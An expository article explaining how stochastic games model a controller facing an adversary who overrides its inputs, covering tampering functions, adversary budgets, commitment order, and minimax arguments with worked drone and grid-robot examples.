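# Computing robust control policies in stochastic games when an adversary can override the controller's inputs

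## Stochastic games between a controller and an adversary

A drone's planning program, the controller, chooses a heading and a speed many times a minute, and a radio link or an onboard network carries these inputs to the motors. Someone with access to the link can change the inputs on the way, so that the controller sends "left" but the motors receive "right" or nothing. Such a change is an input override, and whoever makes it is the adversary. The problem is to find the rule for the controller that performs best against the adversary's most harmful response. The usual mathematical model is the stochastic game, which game theorists developed in the 1950s and control engineers applied to machines under attack in the late 2010s.

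Niu (2022), in *Secure Control for Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems Under Temporal Logic Constraints*, cites reports of cyberattacks on power systems, cars, surgical robots and nuclear reactors, and notes that an attacker can falsify or jam control commands.

### Planning without an adversary

Without an adversary, the controller's problem is a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a finite set of states, each of which records whatever affects what can happen next, such as a drone's position and perhaps its remaining charge. In each state the controller chooses an action from a finite list, and that action determines the probability of each possible next state (the transition probabilities). In Niu's example, a robot on a grid of two rows and three columns has six states and the actions left, right, up and down. When the robot executes "right" in cell 2, it arrives in cell 3 with probability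 0.8 and slips into cell 5 with probability 0.2. Each pair of state and action also has a reward, a number that can be negative to penalize the use of time or fuel.

"Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so how the robot got to cell 2 makes no difference. If the robot's history does affect the probabilities, for example because a motor overheats after a long run, the state should include the motor's temperature.

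A policy is a player's rule for choosing actions. A pure policy names one action in each situation, while a randomised, or mixed, policy gives the probability of choosing each available action. Policies may in general depend on the whole history of play, but a stationary policy depends only on the current state, so it can be stored in a table with one row per state. Neyman proves in *From Markov Chains to Stochastic Games* that a finite MDP with discounted rewards, which count for less the later they arrive, has a pure stationary policy that is optimal from every starting state. A lone planner in such an MDP therefore gains nothing from memory or randomness, though randomness can matter a great deal when there is an adversary.

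### Adding the second player

A stochastic game is an MDP with two players. Niu and Clark (2019), in *Optimal Secure Control with Linear Temporal Logic Constraints*, define it as a tuple which, apart from some labels on the states that they use to express tasks, is

$$(S,\; U_C,\; U_A,\; Pr,\; s_0).$$

Here $S$ is the finite set of states, $U_C$ the controller's actions, $U_A$ the adversary's actions and $s_0$ the initial state. The transition function $Pr(s, u_C, u_A, s')$ gives the probability of moving from state $s$ to $s'$ when the controller chooses $u_C$ and the adversary chooses $u_A$. For any $s$, $u_C$ and $u_A$, these probabilities add up to 1 over all $s'$. If the objective involves rewards, the game also needs a reward function $r(s, u_C, u_A)$.

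In this tuple, $Pr$ includes the effect of the override, so the override has no separate symbol. If the adversary can block the command "left", then $Pr(s, \text{left}, \text{block}, s')$ is the probability that a drone which received no command in $s$ ends up in $s'$. If the adversary can add a number to the steering angle, $Pr$ describes the motion that results from the sum. The same formalism therefore covers different kinds of tampering. It also covers games without tampering, such as Niu's example of a robot chasing an adversary around the six-cell grid, where each of the 36 states is a pair of positions.

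A real drone has infinitely many possible positions, so Niu and Clark first build a finite game from its equation of motion, $x(t+1) = f(x(t), u_C(t), u_A(t), \vartheta(t))$, where $\vartheta$ is a random disturbance. They divide the space into regions and treat each region as one state. For every region and every pair of inputs, they sample positions, simulate one step, and estimate $Pr$ from where the samples land. Any guarantee they derive is for the finite game, and it applies to the drone only to the extent that the game resembles the drone's behavior. Niu and Clark acknowledge that the choice of regions may affect accuracy, but they consider how to choose them outside their scope.

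A small game shows why a controller facing an adversary may need to randomize. A robot has to move one cell to the right. At each step, the controller and the adversary simultaneously choose *move* or *stay*, and the robot advances if their choices match. If the controller uses a pure policy, an adversary who knows the policy can pick the opposite every time, so the robot never arrives. If the controller instead tosses a fair coin at each step, the choices match with probability 1/2 whatever the adversary does, so the robot eventually arrives with probability 1.

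Niu and Clark use nearly the same example, but their robot stays put when both players choose *stay*. That version doesn't support their conclusion, because an adversary who always chooses *stay* would hold the robot in place forever, whether or not the controller flips a coin. The conclusion does follow under the matching rule.

### Fixing one policy, or both

Write $\mu(s, u_C)$ for the probability that the controller's stationary policy $\mu$ picks $u_C$ in state $s$, and $\tau(s, u_A)$ for the same thing on the adversary's side. Once both policies are fixed, nobody has anything left to decide, and what remains is a Markov chain, a process that jumps between states with fixed probabilities:

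$$P^{\mu\tau}(s,s') = \sum_{u_C}\sum_{u_A} Pr(s,u_C,u_A,s')\;\mu(s,u_C)\,\tau(s,u_A).$$

The product $\mu\tau$ appears because the two players draw their actions independently. In the matching game, if the controller chooses *move* with probability $q$ and the adversary does so with probability $p$, the robot advances with probability $qp + (1-q)(1-p)$. At $q = 1/2$ this equals 1/2 for every $p$, so the adversary cannot change the robot's chance of advancing when the controller flips a fair coin.

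Now fix only the controller's policy. The adversary still has a choice in every state, but it faces a one-player problem, with transition probabilities

$$P^{\mu}(s,u_A,s') = \sum_{u_C}\mu(s,u_C)\,Pr(s,u_C,u_A,s').$$

When the controller's stationary policy is fixed, the adversary faces an MDP, and an optimal policy in that MDP is the adversary's best response. Neyman notes that the same reduction works for any player in a stochastic game whose opponents all keep to stationary policies. The reduction is useful in practice because it makes finding a policy's worst-case performance a standard planning problem. With discounted rewards, an adversary who knows the controller's stationary policy always has a pure stationary best response, so it does not need to randomize, although the controller may. If the controller chooses *move* with probability 0.6, the adversary can choose *stay* every time,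 and the robot advances with probability 0.4 per step.

### Three objectives

The controller's best policy also depends on how its performance is measured. Let $J(s;\mu,\tau)$ be the controller's performance when play starts in state $s$ and the players use $\mu$ and $\tau$. Papers on attacked controllers mostly use one of three definitions of $J$.

The discounted reward is

$$J_\gamma(s;\mu,\tau) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,u_{C,t},u_{A,t})\right], \qquad 0 \le \gamma < 1,$$

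where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the random course of play and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. If no single reward exceeds $M$ in size, the sum cannot exceed $M/(1-\gamma)$, so it is always finite. (Neyman multiplies the whole sum by $1-\gamma$, which changes the scale and nothing else.)

The total reward until a terminal state drops the discount and stops counting at $T$, the first time play reaches a state where the game is over:

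$$J_{\text{tot}}(s;\mu,\tau) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,u_{C,t},u_{A,t})\right].$$

This suits a task with a natural end, such as burning as little fuel as possible before landing, but the adversary may be able to stop the game from ever ending.

The third is the reachability objective, the probability of ever reaching a target set of states $G$:

$$J_{\text{reach}}(s;\mu,\tau) = \Pr\nolimits^{\mu\tau}\left(s_t \in G \text{ for some } t \mid s_0 = s\right).$$

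It is a special case of total reward, with a payment of 1 on first entering $G$ and 0 at every other step.

The choice between them matters even in the matching game. The table gives the robot's results when the controller uses one fixed probability of *move* and the adversary plays its best response. For the discounted reward, the robot receives 1 on arrival and $\gamma$ is 0.9. For the total reward, it receives $-1$ at each step.

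| Probability of *move* | Discounted reward | Total reward | Probability of arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.91 | −2 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.53 | −10 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | −∞ | 0 |

A controller that chooses *move* with probability 1/10 takes five times as long on average as one that chooses it with probability 1/2. The reachability objective gives both the same value because it does not penalize delay.

### The guaranteed value

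In a zero-sum game the adversary's gain is exactly the controller's loss, so the adversary wants $J$ as small as possible. The best result that the controller can guarantee is then

$$v(s) = \max_{\mu}\,\min_{\tau}\; J(s;\mu,\tau).$$

For each controller policy $\mu$, the inner minimum is the value under the adversary's most damaging reply. The outer maximum is the best of these worst-case values over all controller policies. The adversary replies to the policy as a whole, without seeing the controller's current coin toss. The first row of the table gives the values for the matching game.

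Strictly speaking, the "max" should be a supremum, because in some games no policy attains $v$, though policies can come arbitrarily close to it. A policy that guarantees at least $v - \varepsilon$, for some small $\varepsilon > 0$, is called $\varepsilon$-optimal.

Assigning tampering a probability, as if it were a random disturbance, and maximising the expected reward can produce a bad policy. Suppose a drone can reach its landing pad by a short route past a mast or a long route over open ground. A sideways push beside the mast causes a crash half the time. Pushes are harmless on the long route, but the battery runs out on one flight in five. If wind pushes the drone on one flight in ten, the short route succeeds with probability 0.95 and the long route with probability 0.8, so the short route is better. An adversary who can override the steering beside the mast will push the drone on every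 flight, which reduces the short route's probability of success to 0.5 and leaves the long route's at 0.8.

The same ordering holds in general. Let $\tau_0$ be an adversary policy that merely imitates the wind, and let $\mu_0$ be the controller's best policy against it. Then

$$\min_\tau J(s;\mu_0,\tau) \;\le\; v(s) \;\le\; J(s;\mu_0,\tau_0),$$

which in the example is $0.5 \le 0.8 \le 0.95$. The figure from the noise model overstates what the controller can guarantee, and the policy from the noise model may guarantee much less than the value. The gap on the right also shows what the guarantee costs: if nobody attacks, the drone on the long route has given up 15 percentage points of success for nothing.

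Niu and Clark attribute the difference to strategy. Wind does not depend on the flight plan, while an intelligent adversary can adapt to a given controller to do the most damage. They also suggest that randomised policies may help because the controller knows little about the adversary's aims. Their earlier conference paper, *Secure Control Under Linear Temporal Logic Constraints*, gives nearly the opposite reason, that the adversary has limited information about the system's state and inputs. The matching game supports the earlier explanation. The controller knows the adversary's aim in that game, and the coin helps because the adversary cannot see how it landed.

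### Where the model comes from

Shapley (1953), in *Stochastic Games*, introduced the model. Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, call it the first general dynamic model of a game. Shapley's games are zero-sum, and both players choose simultaneously in each state. He also assumed that every step carries some chance of ending the game, whatever the players do. If that chance is always at least $\delta$ and no payoff exceeds $M$ in size, the expected total cannot exceed

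$$M + (1-\delta)M + (1-\delta)^2M + \dots = \frac{M}{\delta},$$

as Kalogiannis (2021), in *Shapley's Stochastic Games*, sets out in modern notation. Under this assumption Shapley proved that the game has a value and that both players have optimal stationary policies, which are in general randomised. A discount factor does the same mathematical work as a constant chance $1-\gamma$ of stopping after each step, so his results carry over directly to discounted rewards.

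Everett (1955), in *Recursive Games*, dropped the guarantee that play ends. In a recursive game, the players receive nothing until play enters an absorbing state, which it never leaves and which determines the payoff. A game about reaching a target has this form, with a payoff of 1 in the target and 0 otherwise, including when play never ends. Everett showed that recursive games with finitely many states and actions have a value, but the players' stationary policies are now only epsilon-optimal, as Thuijsman explains in *Recursive Games*. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Recursive game* entry, any Shapley game can be analysed by reducing it to a recursive game, but recursive games are generally harder because play may never end.

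Researchers began applying these games to overridden inputs much later, in about 2018. In their conference paper, Niu and Clark studied a controller that must visit certain states again and again and avoid unsafe ones while an adversary tampers with its inputs. They wrote the task in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "always eventually A" or "never B", and showed that finding the best worst-case chance of completing it is a max-min reachability problem of the kind Everett studied. The 2019 article extends the result to every task the language can express. Both papers restrict the two players to stationary policies and leave the general case for future work.

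## What it means to override an input

The transition function $Pr(s,u_C,u_A,s')$ includes the effect of tampering, but someone has to work out its entries for a particular machine. Niu, Fu and Clark (2018), in *Minimum Violation Control Synthesis on Cyber-Physical Systems under Attacks*, do this with a tampering function $\Gamma$. It gives the input $u$ that reaches the machine when the controller sends $u_C$ and the adversary does $u_A$:

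$$u = \Gamma(u_C, u_A).$$

### Adding, blocking and replacing

In the additive form, $\Gamma(u_C,u_A) = u_C + u_A$, so the adversary leaves the command unchanged by choosing $u_A = 0$. Niu and colleagues consider an attacker who flips several bits in a data packet, so that the drone receives a wrong number. Niu and Clark call this false data injection.

In the blocking form, $\Gamma(u_C,u_A) = u_C \cdot u_A$ with $u_A \in \{0,1\}$, where 1 lets the command through and 0 stops it. The attacker blocks commands by making packets collide at the drone's receiver, a denial-of-service attack. After a block, some machines receive zero, as the product implies, while others repeat their last input. The product also assumes that zero means "do nothing", which is true of a motor's thrust but not of a steering angle, where zero means "straight ahead".

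In full replacement, $\Gamma(u_C,u_A) = u_A$, so the machine receives the adversary's input. McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning*, use a more flexible version, in which the adversary can replace $u_C$ only with an input from a feasible set $B(s,u_C)$. If the adversary sees $u_C$ before acting, this version also covers the other forms. For blocking, $B$ contains only $u_C$ and zero. For an addition of size at most $\varepsilon$, it contains every input within $\varepsilon$ of $u_C$. An adversary that must choose the addition without seeing $u_C$ is weaker, because it cannot aim for a particular result.

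Now let $P(s,u,s')$ be the probability that the machine moves from $s$ to $s'$ when it receives $u$. The game's transition function is then

$$Pr(s,u_C,u_A,s') = P\big(s,\Gamma(u_C,u_A),s'\big).$$

The machine follows the same $P$ as before. The survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024) makes the same point that a perturbed action changes what happens but not the environment's transition function. An engineer who already has an MDP of the machine therefore needs new measurements only if $\Gamma$ can produce inputs that the controller never sends.

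A machine that repeats its last input when a command is blocked needs a larger state, because the effect of a block depends on that input. The state becomes a pair $(s,w)$, where $w$ is the last input. The machine applies $u = u_C$ if the command gets through and $u = w$ if it doesn't, then moves to $(s',u)$ with probability $P(s,u,s')$. With $n$ machine states and $m$ inputs, the game has $nm$ states.

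### One command on a small grid

For example, suppose a robot is in cell 5, the centre of a three-by-three grid whose cells are numbered 1 to 9 from the top left. An input is a pair giving the number of steps right and up, so "right" is $(1,0)$. With probability 0.9, the robot makes the move it receives, and otherwise it stays put. If it receives $(0,0)$, it always stays put.

Suppose the controller sends "right". Suppose also that an adversary who can add to this input can add one step up or down, while an adversary who can replace it can substitute any of the four ordinary moves.

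| Tampering | Input received | Next cell |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0) | 6 with probability 0.9, 5 with 0.1 |
| Add one step up | (1, 1) | 3 with probability 0.9, 5 with 0.1 |
| Add one step down | (1, −1) | 9 with probability 0.9, 5 with 0.1 |
| Block, robot receives zero | (0, 0) | 5 with probability 1 |
| Block, robot repeats an earlier "up" | (0, 1) | 2 with probability 0.9, 5 with 0.1 |
| Replace with "left" | (−1, 0) | 4 with probability 0.9, 5 with 0.1 |
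| Replace with "down" | (0, −1) | 8 with probability 0.9, 5 with 0.1 |

If there is a pit in cell 9, the adversary who adds to the controller's input can put the robot into it in one step. The adversary who replaces the input needs at least two, because none of the four ordinary moves is diagonal. Replacement is the stronger attack when its feasible set contains everything that addition can produce, but here that set lacks the diagonal move.

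### Attacks that are not input overrides

An adversary can also interfere with the rest of the control loop. McMahan and colleagues compare several attacks on a controller that moves a robot for 20 steps on a ten-by-ten grid with lava in some cells. The controller earns 1 for entering the goal and 1 for each further step there, and loses 20 whenever the robot enters lava. Without an attack, its optimal policy earns 3. The adversary can act only in two unmonitored regions, at the top right and bottom left, but the policy's route runs through one of them. The best attack with false observations cuts the score to −100, and the best replacement of actions cuts it to −160. Moving the robot itself to another cell cuts the score only to 0, because the robot walks straight out of the lava again.

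False sensor readings work through the controller's own policy. If the robot is in cell 5 and the adversary reports cell 2, the controller sends whatever its policy prescribes for cell 2. A controller that sends "right" in every cell is immune to false positions, but not to input overrides. For one fixed pure policy, false readings have the same effect as overrides by an adversary that can choose only the inputs the policy prescribes for the positions it can fake. Those inputs change whenever the controller changes its policy, so the two planning problems are different. McMahan and colleagues prove that with false observations even an approximately optimal defence is NP-hard to compute, which rules out a fast general algorithm unless P = NP. They can compute an optimal defence against replaced actions in polynomial time if the controller sees the true state and the adversary only wants to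 minimise the controller's reward.

Uncertainty about transition probabilities is uncertainty about $P$ itself. The controller's command arrives unchanged, but the floor may be more slippery than the model assumes. An override can sometimes have exactly the same effect. Suppose the robot's chance of staying put is between 0.1 and 0.3. An adversary who blocks "right" with probability $q$ makes the robot stay put with probability $0.1 + 0.9q$, so limiting the adversary to $q \le 2/9$ gives the same range. In other cases, no override can reproduce the change in $P$. *Adversarial Robustness Verification and Attack Synthesis in Stochastic Systems* (Oakley, Oprea and Tripakis, 2021) describes a warehouse robot whose attacker removes a shelf or barrier, exposing the robot to hazards it could not reach before.

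Such cases may still be stochastic games, even without a tampering function. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, shows how to rewrite them so that the adversary's action is to choose transition probabilities from an allowed set. If each state and action pair has its own set, the controller moves first and the adversary replies. If each state has a single convex set covering all its actions together, the game is concurrent.

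The rewriting can change the problem, because uncertain probabilities usually stay fixed, while an adversary can choose again at every step. Grand-Clément shows that this difference doesn't matter for discounted rewards under either kind of set, because the adversary has an optimal stationary policy. It can matter a great deal when one unknown affects several states. Suppose a robot stands in the middle of a three-cell corridor, its target is the right-hand cell, and a wiring fault may have permanently swapped "left" and "right". If moves never fail, the controller can send "right", see which way the robot goes, and reach the target within three steps. But an adversary who sees each command and chooses whether to swap it can keep the robot from the target for ever.

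An adversary who falsifies the rewards sent to a controller with a fixed policy doesn't change the robot's path. If the controller is still learning from its rewards, it may adopt a worse policy, which would change the path. A stochastic game can include this attack by letting $u_A$ affect the reward $r(s,u_C,u_A)$ but not the transition probabilities.

For machines with continuous motion, an adversary who overrides the input may not be able to reproduce every direct push on the machine. Lutter, Mannor and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Value Iteration for Continuous Control Tasks*, consider systems of the form $\dot{x} = a(x) + B(x)u$, where $\dot{x}$ is the rate of change of the state and the matrix $B(x)$ gives the effect of the input $u$. Adding $\xi_u$ to the input adds $B(x)\xi_u$ to $\dot{x}$, so every additive override is equivalent to a direct push, but an override can reproduce a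 direct push only if the push has the form $B(x)\xi_u$. On a cart that balances a pole, for example, the motor drives only the cart, so tampering with the motor cannot reproduce the effect of flicking the pole.

Lutter and colleagues note that a single adversary with a large enough set of disturbances could represent all these attacks, but the resulting policy would be too conservative.

### Extra actions for the adversary

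Giving the adversary more actions can never raise the value that the controller can guarantee. Let $\mathcal{T}$ be the adversary's original set of policies and $\mathcal{T}^+$ its set after it gains some actions. Every policy in $\mathcal{T}$ is also in $\mathcal{T}^+$, since the adversary can ignore the new actions. A minimum over a larger set cannot be higher, so for every controller policy $\mu$

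$$\min_{\tau\in\mathcal{T}^+} J(s;\mu,\tau) \;\le\; \min_{\tau\in\mathcal{T}} J(s;\mu,\tau).$$

Taking the maximum over $\mu$ on both sides preserves the inequality, and the two sides become the new value and the old one. The argument works for any objective $J$, provided that the old actions keep the same effects and the controller keeps the same set of policies.

The value need not fall, though. On the lava grid, McMahan and colleagues' defence algorithm finds a path that passes between the two unmonitored regions and still earns 3 against the strongest attack. The value of the game was always 3, and the score of −160 came from one policy that ignored the adversary.

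At the other extreme, the adversary can replace every input in every state. Then

$$Pr(s,u_C,u_A,s') = P(s,u_A,s'),$$

and $u_C$ has disappeared from the right-hand side. If rewards depend on the input that the machine receives, $J(s;\mu,\tau)$ is the same for every $\mu$. The controller's best policy does no better than its worst, and the value is whatever the adversary gets by steering the machine alone. A planning algorithm would still return a policy, but an arbitrary one. Lutter and colleagues accordingly require the disturbance to come from a limited set, because an unlimited adversary would keep the controller from learning the task. Unlimited addition is just as bad if the adversary sees $u_C$, since it can add $u - u_C$ to produce any input $u$.

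### Limits on the adversary

A common approach is to limit the size of the disturbance the adversary can add to the controller's action. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (Nie, Fu and colleagues, 2025) lets the adversary add a vector $\delta$ to the action as long as no component of $\delta$ exceeds $\varepsilon$ in magnitude. Lutter and colleagues consider a similar limit on each component and also a limit on the vector's total length. With two motors and a limit of 1, the limit on each component lets the adversary disturb both motors by 1 at once, but the limit on total length does not, because that vector has length 1.41. In Lutter and colleagues' model, the worst disturbance always reaches the limit.

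In other models, the adversary can override the input only in certain places, as on the lava grid, and its only action elsewhere is to do nothing. Oakley and colleagues similarly restrict attacks on transition probabilities. Their adversary can alter only the transitions out of selected states, or only selected transitions, and can change each probability by at most $\varepsilon$. A model may also give the adversary control of the input only with some fixed probability at each step.

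A model can also attach a cost to the adversary's actions. In *Stochastic Games with Minimally Bounded Action Costs* (Mguni, 2024), each action by either player incurs at least a fixed minimum cost, so both players have to decide when to act as well as what to do. Acting is worthwhile in fewer states as the cost rises.

Mguni also considers a fixed budget, such as a cap on the number of actions. A budget makes the adversary's options depend on the past, so the state has to include the number $b$ of remaining overrides:

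$$Pr\big((s,b),u_C,u_A,(s',b')\big) = P\big(s,\Gamma(u_C,u_A),s'\big),$$

where $b' = b-1$ if the adversary tampers and $b' = b$ if it does nothing. At $b = 0$ it can only do nothing. A budget of $k$ overrides multiplies the number of states by $k+1$, and the result is an ordinary stochastic game.

Suppose a drone has to pass a crane and then a mast. A push causes a crash with probability 0.2 at the crane and 0.5 at the mast, and without a push the drone passes safely. An adversary with one push should save it for the mast, because the drone's chance of success is then 0.5, compared with 0.8 if the push comes at the crane. An adversary with two pushes should use both, which lowers the chance to $0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.4$. The adversary's best action at the crane therefore depends on how many pushes it has left, so its policy must take into account that number as well as the drone's position.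 A stationary policy can do this if the state is enlarged to include the number of pushes left.

*Optimal control in the presence of an intelligent jammer with limited actions*, by Gupta, Langbort and Basar, studies the same trade-off for a jammer that can block the control signal only a limited number of times over $N$ steps. The optimal jammer follows a threshold rule at each step, jamming on one side of the threshold and saving its remaining actions on the other.

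A budget that is justified for random errors may not be justified for an adversary. *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice* (2012) limits the number of states whose parameters deviate from their expected values, because few states will deviate if each does so independently with a small probability. An adversary's attacks are not independent, so its budget needs a different justification, such as a jammer's limited battery or an alarm that too many attacks would set off. McMahan and colleagues suggest better detection to restrict an adversary who would otherwise be too powerful for any defence.

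The size of the enlarged state space also depends on what the budget counts. A budget of three overrides adds only a counter with four values. But if the adversary can permanently corrupt up to three of 100 states, one at a time as play goes on, the enlarged state has to record which ones it has corrupted so far, and there are 166,751 possible sets.

The controller can use the counter only if it knows how many overrides are left. On the small grid, when a robot stays in cell 5 after the command "right", the adversary may have blocked the move, or the robot may have slipped. If the controller cannot tell which happened, it no longer knows $b$, and part of the game's state is hidden from it.

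## Who commits first and who sees what

An adversary can know the controller's policy without knowing what the controller will do next. Suppose an adversary copies a robot's planning program and reads that in cell 5 the robot goes right with probability 0.7 and up with probability 0.3. The adversary then knows the policy but can only guess the next move. An adversary who taps the link to the motors can read every command before it arrives, even without having seen the program. Papers on attacked controllers call both situations "Stackelberg", although the controller may be able to guarantee a much better outcome when the adversary knows only the policy.

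### Known policies and visible actions

Whether the adversary sees the current action depends on the timing within each step. In concurrent play, both players choose at the same time, so neither sees the other's current choice. In turn-based play, only one player acts in each state. If the adversary reads each command before tampering with it, the game is turn-based and each step has two parts. The controller chooses $u_C$ in state $s$, which leads to an intermediate state $(s,u_C)$, where the adversary chooses $u_A$. With $n$ original states and $m$ inputs, this game has $n+nm$ states.

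Whether the adversary knows the policy depends on who commits first. In the Stackelberg setting, the controller commits to a policy $\mu$ and the adversary replies with a best response to it. In the Nash setting, the players pick their policies without knowing each other's. A solution is then a Nash equilibrium, a pair $(\mu^*,\tau^*)$ in which each policy is a best response to the other:

$$J(s;\mu,\tau^*) \;\le\; J(s;\mu^*,\tau^*) \;\le\; J(s;\mu^*,\tau) \quad\text{for all } \mu \text{ and } \tau.$$

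In Niu and Clark's game, the adversary knows the controller's policy but acts at the same time as the controller. It can watch the system for as long as it likes before attacking, which lets it learn how often the controller chooses each action. Zhong, Lavaei and colleagues (2021) also call their game a Stackelberg game in *Automata-Based Controller Synthesis for Stochastic Systems*, but their adversary chooses its action after seeing the controller's current input. Real attackers differ in the same way. A jammer that has to pick a radio channel before the drone transmits cannot see the current action, while one that listens first and then blocks the channel in use can.

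The difference can matter a lot, as it does for the robot that advances only when both players choose *move* or both choose *stay*. The table gives the probability of arrival that the controller can guarantee.

| | Adversary does not see the current action | Adversary sees the current action |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary does not know the policy | 1 (concurrent, Nash) | 0 (turn-based) |
| Adversary knows the policy | 1 (concurrent, Stackelberg) | 0 (turn-based, Stackelberg) |

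The controller secures the 1s in the left column by tossing a fair coin at each step, even if the adversary knows this strategy. But if the adversary sees how the coin landed, it can choose the opposite every time, and the robot never moves.

An adversary who always stays would make all four entries 0 under the rule Niu and Clark print, where the robot stays put if both players choose *stay*.

de Alfaro, Henzinger and Kupferman, in *Concurrent Reachability Games*, give a version that works. One player throws a snowball at the left or right window while the other stands behind one of them, and they play until the snowball hits. A thrower who tosses a coin each time hits eventually with probability 1. De Alfaro and colleagues explain that a randomised policy postpones the choice until the moment of play, so the opponent cannot prepare for it. They also note an equivalent procedure, which is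 to draw one pure policy at random before the game starts. The robot's controller could toss all its coins in advance and store the results in a list, provided that the adversary never gets the list.

In *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, Conitzer (2016) draws the same distinction for a player who commits first. Committing to a mixture differs from randomising over which pure policy to commit to, because in the second case the opponent sees the result of the draw. The difference matters in software, where "random" choices usually come from a generator started from a seed. An adversary who knows both the program and the seed can work out every action in advance, and so can keep the coin-tossing robot from ever arriving.

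### When randomising stops helping

Let $Q(u,a)$ be the controller's expected result if it sends $u$, the adversary does $a$, and both play optimally afterwards. If the adversary sees $u$ first, it can pick the worst $a$ for each $u$ separately. A controller that sends $u$ with probability $\mu(u)$ then gets

$$\sum_u \mu(u)\,\min_a Q(u,a) \;\le\; \max_u \min_a Q(u,a).$$

The left side is an average, and an average can't exceed its largest term. The controller therefore does at least as well by sending the single best $u$ every time. This is partly why Zhong and colleagues let their adversary see the current input. They want deterministic policies, which they consider more practical, and this order of moves makes such policies sufficient.

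If the adversary doesn't see $u$, it has to pick one $a$ to use against everything the controller might send, and the controller gets

$$\min_a \sum_u \mu(u)\,Q(u,a) \;\ge\; \sum_u \mu(u)\,\min_a Q(u,a).$$

A guarantee against an adversary who sees each action therefore also holds against one who doesn't. Assuming the adversary sees each action is safe when nobody knows how fast the attacker is, but it can be very pessimistic. For the matching robot, a planner that makes this assumption will report a guaranteed probability of 0 even if the real adversary can't see the robot's actions, and it won't favor the coin over other policies.

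The adversary gains nothing from seeing the controller's input if the same override is the most harmful one whatever the input is. This is true of a drone flying beside a mast if a sideways push is the most harmful override at any speed.

### Why announcing a policy costs nothing

If the adversary acts without seeing the controller's chosen input, knowing the controller's policy doesn't change the value the controller can guarantee. This follows from von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem. Suppose a controller must send a drone one command on channel A or channel B, and the adversary can jam one channel. The entries below are the probabilities that the command arrives.

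| | Adversary jams A | Adversary jams B |
|---|---|---|
| Controller sends on A | 0 | 0.9 |
| Controller sends on B | 0.6 | 0 |

With pure policies, the order of commitment matters a great deal. If the controller announces its channel first, the adversary jams that channel and the command never arrives. If the adversary announces first, its best choice is to jam A, and the controller gets 0.6 on channel B.

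Now let the controller use A with probability $p$. The command arrives with probability $0.6(1-p)$ if the adversary jams A and $0.9p$ if it jams B. The smaller of these probabilities is largest when they are equal, at $p = 0.4$, where both are 0.36. So the controller can announce that it will use A with probability 0.4 and still guarantee at least a 0.36 chance that the command arrives. It uses the better channel less than half the time because a higher $p$ would make jamming A more damaging.

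Suppose instead that the adversary commits first, to jamming A with probability $q$. The controller gets $0.9(1-q)$ on A and $0.6q$ on B. The adversary minimizes the larger of the two by choosing $q = 0.6$, where both are again 0.36. The adversary can therefore hold the controller to 0.36 without knowing the controller's policy, so the controller loses nothing by announcing it.

The minimax theorem states that the two calculations agree for every finite table of payoffs. If $A$ is the table and $x$ and $y$ are the players' lists of probabilities, then

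$$\max_{x}\,\min_{y}\; x^{\mathsf T}\!A\,y \;=\; \min_{y}\,\max_{x}\; x^{\mathsf T}\!A\,y.$$

Conitzer deduces that in such a zero-sum game, the best mixed strategies to commit to are exactly those a player can use in a Nash equilibrium.

The result protects a controller only if it plays optimally. If the controller uses channel A with probability 0.7, an adversary who knows this jams A and cuts the chance of arrival to 0.18. An adversary who doesn't know this and plays safe, with $q=0.6$, cuts it only to 0.36.

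*Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) discusses two programs that schedule security patrols, one for police at Los Angeles International Airport and one for US air marshals. Both assume that attackers study the randomised schedule before they strike. Real attackers may not, since surveillance takes resources, and a defender may not know whether to plan for the Stackelberg or the Nash setting. In a finite zero-sum game this choice doesn't matter, because the same policies are optimal in both settings. But the deployed patrol games are not zero-sum, and in general-sum games the two settings can call for different policies.

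### From one command to a whole flight

A stochastic game is a long series of such decisions, and the minimax theorem does not apply directly to whole stationary policies. The theorem's proof requires the controller's result to be convex in the adversary's policy, meaning that a mixture of two adversary policies never gives the controller more than the average of its results against each. Suppose the controller in the matching game always chooses *move*, and receives 1 on arrival with a discount factor of 0.9. It gets 1 if the adversary always chooses *move* and 0 if the adversary always chooses *stay*, an average of 0.5. If the adversary instead mixes the two by tossing a fair coin at every step, the controller gets 0.91, which is more than that average.

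Shapley's theorem avoids the problem by treating one state at a time. Let $v(s)$ be the value of state $s$. Each pair of actions in $s$ has a payoff, made up of the immediate reward and the discounted value of the next state:

$$Q_v(s,u_C,u_A) = r(s,u_C,u_A) + \gamma\sum_{s'}Pr(s,u_C,u_A,s')\,v(s').$$

For each state, these payoffs form a finite table, so the minimax theorem does apply. Shapley showed that there is exactly one function $v$ for which the table for each state $s$ has value $v(s)$.

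Now let the controller announce that in every state it will use an optimal mixture for that state's table. Whatever the adversary does, the expected reward at each step plus $\gamma$ times the expected value of the next state is at least the value of the current state. Applying this $n$ times gives

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\gamma^t r_t\right] + \gamma^n\,\mathbb{E}\big[v(s_n)\big] \;\ge\; v(s_0).$$

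As $n$ grows, $\gamma^n$ and the second term both go to zero, so the total discounted reward is at least $v(s_0)$. By the same argument, the adversary can keep the reward to at most $v(s_0)$ by using its own optimal mixture in each state. The order of commitment therefore makes no difference in a finite discounted game either, even if the adversary's policy depends on the full history of play.

A reachability objective has no discount, so the second term need not vanish. Everett's theorem applies here and gives the controller stationary policies that are only epsilon-optimal, so a controller that announces one of them loses at most epsilon. Niu and Clark instead cite von Neumann's theorem at this point, which covers only a single payoff table.

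### Why the adversary's reply can be pure

Once the controller has announced a stationary policy $\mu$, the adversary faces an MDP. Let $w(s)$ be the lowest discounted reward to which it can hold the controller from state $s$. Then

$$w(s) = \min_{u_A}\sum_{u_C}\mu(s,u_C)\Big[r(s,u_C,u_A) + \gamma\sum_{s'}Pr(s,u_C,u_A,s')\,w(s')\Big].$$

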